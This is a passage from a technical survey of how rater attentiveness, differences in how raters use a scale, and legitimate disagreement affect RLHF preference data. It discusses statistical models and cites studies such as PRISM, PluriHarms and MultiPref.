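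The team's alternative is to show the annotator some comparisons twice. Someone who guesses will give the same answer half the time. A careful annotator will nearly always repeat the first answer, with some allowance, δ, for changes of mind on close calls. The probability of a repeated answer is

$$P(\text{same answer twice})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

This method needs no experts or answer key, and it doesn't penalize annotators with unusual tastes. But again, the data determine only the product η(1 − δ). If an annotator repeats 90% of their answers, the product is 0.8. That annotator could be guessing on a fifth of the comparisons and never changing their mind, or could always be careful and find a fifth of them too close to call. To tell which, the company has to know roughly how large δ is.

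Repeating a comparison also shows how careful annotators are but not whether their choices are correct. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will one who always picks the worse answer. Claveau found the same weakness in repeated readings from a biased instrument.

### Two models of unequal quality

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but may click on either answer just to get on with their work. Gold items and repeated questions are poorly suited to detecting this, because users write their own prompts and don't have to answer anything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be better. Attentive users should then prefer the better model's answers more often than careless users do.

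Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. The user prefers the stronger model with probability

$$P(\text{stronger model preferred})=\tfrac12+\eta\,\bigl(\mu-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

If μ is 74% and a user prefers the stronger model 62% of the time, η is (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. This is Donmez and colleagues' formula for a single rater with a known base rate, with the models' relative quality in place of the base rate. The design needs two unequal models because if both answers come from the same model, μ is 50% and the comparisons can't distinguish reliable users from unreliable ones.

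When μ is unknown, a user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with μ at 60%, or attentive only a fifth of the time, with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 30 comparisons and a true value of 74%, the standard error would be 8 percentage points, and the user with η = 0.5 could easily get an estimate of 0.38 or 0.75. If μ is the same for everyone, though, an error in estimating it doesn't change how users rank by attentiveness, so a company that only wants to drop the least attentive fifth just needs to know which model is better.

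The assumption that μ is the same for everyone is more worrying. Someone who asks only simple questions, which both models answer well, might prefer the stronger model only 55% of the time even when paying full attention. If the company assumes 74%, that user will appear to have an η of about 0.2. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would also look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

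They tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. The attentive choices came from a reward model, and the rest were random. They then trained a chatbot by DPO on either all the choices or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often it beat its untrained version. These are the results for three pairs of models.

| Share of comparisons the stronger model wins | All users | Most attentive users, as inferred | Most attentive users, if known |
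|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method works in this setting and fails where the formula implies it must. But every simulated user had the same preferences, taken from one reward model, and inattention was simulated only as random choice. Real users may also favour whichever answer appears first or finishes sooner, and the simulation can't show how well the method would work with them.

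### Choosing whom to ask

If a developer already knows how reliable the raters are, it can use that knowledge to decide whom to ask about each comparison. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that asking a less reliable rater is often more informative than asking the most reliable one.

Suppose we know that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A rater with *b* = 10 will choose A at least 99% of the time whichever it is, so we learn almost nothing about the size of the gap from their answers. A rater with *b* = 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller, choosing A 62% of the time if it is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so a few dozen of their answers are usually enough to tell which gap is right.

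The team simulated 21 raters with *b* between 0 and 4, who answered 100 questions about restaurants. Asking the rater whose answer was expected to improve the estimates most worked better than always asking the most reliable rater. The system needed reliable raters at first to establish which restaurants were better, but later it did better with noisier raters, whose answers showed how much better those restaurants were.

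Freedman and colleagues extended the idea to raters who charge different fees, and to a system that must act while still learning. In one simulation, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask any of three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One professor guesses, one does only slightly better than guessing, and one is almost always right. A system that could choose its professor learned the papers' values much more accurately than one that was given a professor at random.

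Both studies rely on knowing *b*, at least up to a common scale. The argument for asking noisy raters depends entirely on knowing *b*, because a 62% preference for A means a gap of 0.5 if *b* is 1 and a gap of 1 if *b* is 0.5. Choosing whom to ask therefore uses knowledge about reliability that the developer must get from somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Raters who use the scale differently

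Some raters give scores as well as choosing between answers, and they don't all use the scale in the same way. One person's scores may run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, even if both rank the answers identically. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

$$\text{rater's score}=\text{slope}\times\text{reward}+\text{offset}+\text{noise}$$

The rewards come from a reward model trained on everyone's choices, which serves as the common reference. Most raters have given too few scores to estimate the slope of their own line well, so the method shrinks each estimate towards the group's average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters and *V* is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, true slopes have a standard deviation of 4, and a rater's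 own data suggest a slope of 20. If the standard error of that estimate is 8, the weight is 0.2 and the method uses 12. If the standard error is 2, the weight is 0.8 and the method uses 18.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, who scored answers from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points when one line was fitted to everybody. It fell to 23.7 with a separate line for each person and to 23.3 with shrinkage, a total reduction of 8.6%. Only the smaller part of this gain depended on the slopes, which describe how people respond to quality. Some of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the answers, because knowing that a person tends to give high scores already helps to predict their next one.

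As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer. Raj proves this and confirms it on the data, where 68.3% of choices were predicted correctly both with and without the correction. PEBS therefore doesn't identify the raters who are right. A low slope may belong to a careful person who uses a narrow range of scores or to a careless one whose scores have little to do with quality. Telling them apart would also require measuring how far each rater's scores scatter around the line.

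The correction may still matter for training, which uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. In one trial, a chatbot trained on uncorrected rewards got worse once training had changed it enough, while one trained on corrected rewards did not.

Raj also tested whether a developer could adjust for raters' backgrounds instead of using individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was detectably related to the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the offsets.

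## When raters disagree without anyone being wrong

Liu and colleagues explain that the standard model of RLHF assumes one hidden reward behind everyone's choices. The assumption is reasonable for the question about South Africa's president, where a rater who preferred "Jacob Zuma" was mistaken. It is less reasonable for another real prompt, which asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 53 words long and the other 356, and raters disagreed about which was better.

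### Seventy raters and thirty

Suppose 100 raters compare pairs of answers. In 60% of the pairs, the answers are equally accurate and differ only in length. Seventy raters prefer the shorter answer, 30 prefer the longer one, and all report their preferences sincerely. In the other 40% of pairs, one answer is more accurate, and every rater has a 90% chance of choosing it.

A model that assumes one true answer and gives each rater a single accuracy will side with the 70 whenever a pair differs only in length. It therefore estimates these accuracies:

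$$\text{the 70: }\;0.6\times1+0.4\times0.9=96\%\qquad\text{the 30: }\;0.6\times0+0.4\times0.9=36\%$$

The two groups are equally good at recognizing accuracy, but the model now treats the 30 as wrong more often than right and reverses their votes. If a developer uses these estimates on a new pair, and three raters from the 30 all agree on which answer is more accurate, the true odds that they are right are 729 to 1, but the model gives them a 15% chance. This reversal happens whenever the choice depends on length in more than 44% of the pairs. Below that, the model still gives the 30 too little weight but doesn't reverse their votes.

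More data from the same raters won't help. The 36% is how often the 30 raters agree with the answers the model treats as true, and further comparisons would only measure that rate more precisely.

A reward model that pools everyone's choices has a similar problem. If 70% of raters prefer the brief answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than the other answer. In the ideal case, the final stage of training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the brief answer by *e*^(0.85/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.2, a chatbot that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving the brief one 99% of the time.

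*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. Borda count doesn't reflect how much each person gains or loses. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the users who rate it come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users each gain 1 unit from the omission and the other 20% each lose 10, the average user is 1.2 units worse off, but the comparisons still favour the omission by 80 to 20.

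Something like the 70–30 case may occur in real data. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran Dawid and Skene's method on two sets of safety ratings with more than 100 raters each. The method assigned a probability above 99% to a single answer for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognized unsafe items about 80% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli thinks the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The ratings can't establish this, as Kohli partly concedes, because someone who believes each item really is safe or unsafe could accept the method's results.

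### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may disagree because some made a mistake, they value different things, they read the question differently, or some have no settled preference. A developer should discount mistakes, represent different values, rewrite unclear questions, and drop or down-weight answers with no preference behind them. Asking again in different ways can help tell these causes apart.

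| Cause | Same item again | Same content, reworded | Answers in the other order | Comparison across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Answer often changes | Often changes | May follow position | Little pattern |
| Different values | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Groups differ on many related items |
| Different readings | Stays the same | Changes if the new wording settles the meaning | Stays the same | Groups differ where the unclear word matters |
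| No settled preference | Often changes | Often changes | Often changes | Little pattern |

Carelessness and unsettled preferences look similar here, but gold items can tell them apart. A rater with no settled preference still gets clear-cut questions right. Mistakes from ignorance are harder to detect because the rater will repeat them, so finding them requires checking the facts against an outside source.

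Few data sets allow such tests. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference data sets have either one annotator per item or a single consensus label.

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the data sets that Huang and colleagues used for reliability-weighted training. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The team read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, often more than one per comparison. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers were a likely cause in only 14% and 24%. But the team inferred the causes from the texts, and a difference in length doesn't show whether the raters had different tastes, read the prompt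 differently or chose carelessly.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence about what raters meant. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. In the fitted models, a typical annotator had an 18% chance of departing from the consensus but only a 7% chance of later rejecting their own label. Much of the disagreement therefore seems not to have been error by the annotators' own standards. But with only four annotators, the 7% figure could be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

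Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a task has one truth or several. They examine what predicts whether one annotator will accept another's label. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, a single truth is plausible and some items are simply hard. If it depends mostly on the annotators, there are probably several defensible answers.

Another test comes from cultural consensus theory, which infers a group's shared answers and grades each member against them. The researcher tabulates how often each pair of people agree, corrects for chance, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying pattern explains. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule that a first eigenvalue more than three times the second is evidence of one shared set of answers.

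The 100 raters would pass this test, with a ratio of 3.4. If every pair of answers differed only in length, the ratio would be infinite, because the two groups would be exact opposites and one pattern would explain everything. The split would still be visible in the signs of the raters' scores on that pattern, which would be positive for the 70 and negative for the 30, so researchers need to check the signs as well as the ratio.

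### Inconsistent answers in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions at different times and, on several issues, gave answers that were only weakly related.

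They looked for similar instability in PRISM's 0-to-100 scores and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, responses with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Of the remaining five, four looked like confusion about the task and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

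The other data set came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This is direct evidence that wording affects ratings, but it comes from only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

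The paper's headline result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the detailed results in its appendix support smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, the majority judgment changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Together these counts make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

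The measure of inconsistency behind these results is also questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. They didn't use repeated or reworded prompts. Li and colleagues had deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who rates a mild prompt about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 95 looks less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. This may be one reason the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

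Even a better measure of consistency wouldn't show that raters are answering the intended question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each person could still rate the same items the same way every time. To detect these different interpretations, a researcher can interview raters about what they took the word to mean, or look for items that divide two groups whose members otherwise answer alike.

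Differences between groups may explain only a little of the disagreement. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. Such traits and their interactions explained 7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. The disagreement is systematic, as Li and colleagues say, but someone's background would be a poor guide to their individual ratings.

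### A rater's state of mind

A rater's judgments may also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction *f* of the judgments come from raters under such strain, and the strain raises the probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the pooled preference shifts by *f*δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

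Averaging more judgments doesn't remove this shift because the strain pushes them all in the same direction, as shared mistakes do with AI judges. The reward gap grows by only 0.12, but at λ = 0.2 that would raise the chatbot's odds of giving the supportive answer by about 80%.

This hypothesis has no direct evidence from people who compare AI outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on reports of strain among content moderators, who often work under similar arrangements. One test they propose is to check whether a rater's choices drift during a session as distressing prompts accumulate. Repeating some comparisons early and late in a shift would be a more direct test, because the rater would be comparing the same answers both times.

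### Several answer keys

Instead of assuming a single truth, a model can give each group its own hidden answers. In the 70–30 case, a model with two answer keys would estimate that each group is always right about length by its own standard, and right about accuracy 90% of the time. The groups would be easy to find if raters judged the same pairs, because two raters from the same group would agree on 93% of the pairs and two from different groups on only 33%.

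*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several sets of answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and models each cluster's perspective.

The main drawback is that the model may treat a shared mistake as a difference of opinion. If 30 raters misread the scale and consistently chose the answer they liked less, a model with several answer keys could give them their own key. No one can tell from the reports alone whether these raters made a mistake or want the opposite of what the others want. Someone also has to decide how many groups to allow and which group's answers the chatbot should follow.

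### A distribution of rewards

Another option is to estimate how much people's opinions of an answer vary, as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward for each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the rewards for two answers vary independently, then

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

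where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% preference for A implies that the gap between the means is 0.52 times the combined spread. It could be a gap of 0.52 with a spread of 1, or a gap of 1 with a spread of 1.9. As with a rater's *b* and the reward gap, the choices fix only a ratio.

Zhang and colleagues also use ties and whether raters preferred an answer slightly or strongly, which gives their model more information. It predicts individual choices as well as a standard reward model does, with both at 66%, but it is better at identifying comparisons on which raters disagreed. Given one of these from MultiPref and one on which raters agreed, it would pick out the contested one 62% of the time, while the standard model would do so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A rate of 62% is still too low for a developer to rely on the model to find contested comparisons.

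A developer could use the spread of rewards to make a chatbot cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on choices by two sets of raters, one looking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. The two standards conflict when a prompt tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous help, so the rewards for such answers have a wide spread. Penalizing wide spreads made the reward model much less likely to favour those answers.

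But a wide spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and careless raters widen it too. Learning the spread also takes more labels than the three to five per item in most data sets. When Kohli trained models to reproduce the split among 100 annotators, about ten labels per item gave most of the improvement in matching the proportions, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

### A reward for each user

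A chatbot could instead learn each user's preferences, giving full answers to the 30 and brief ones to the 70. On PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that models adapted to individuals predicted each person's harm ratings better than models of the consensus did.

This requires each user to have settled preferences and to make enough choices. It also makes errors harder to find. With one shared reward, other people's choices can expose a mistake, but a reward fitted to one person's choices will treat that person's mistakes as preferences. Some preferences also affect other people. If a user sees no harm in instructions for disabling a reactor's safety controls, that isn't a reason to provide them.

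### When to keep a single truth

Assuming a single truth makes the most sense when the question has a factual answer or one response is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that combining ratings works when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the task. Disagreement is then mostly error, and methods like Dawid and Skene's can reduce it. Using several truths in such cases would waste data and treat mistakes as correct answers, for example if 30 of the 100 raters believed that Jacob Zuma was still president.

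A single reward may be unable to represent even the pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which two thirds of choices favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. This can happen if a third of the raters rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater is coherent, but no reward can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best reward scores all three equally and predicts an even split for every pair. A more detailed reward model can make this problem worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so can expose more cycles like this one.

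Evaluation can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref comparisons, about as often as when raters agreed (73%). A chatbot that asks for clarification or declines a borderline request may therefore lose points for a choice that many people would support.

A practical compromise is to ask the 100 raters two questions: which answer is more accurate, and which length they prefer. The developer can then combine everyone's judgments of accuracy and let users choose the length. This takes more of the raters' time, and it works only if they can judge accuracy without being swayed by length.
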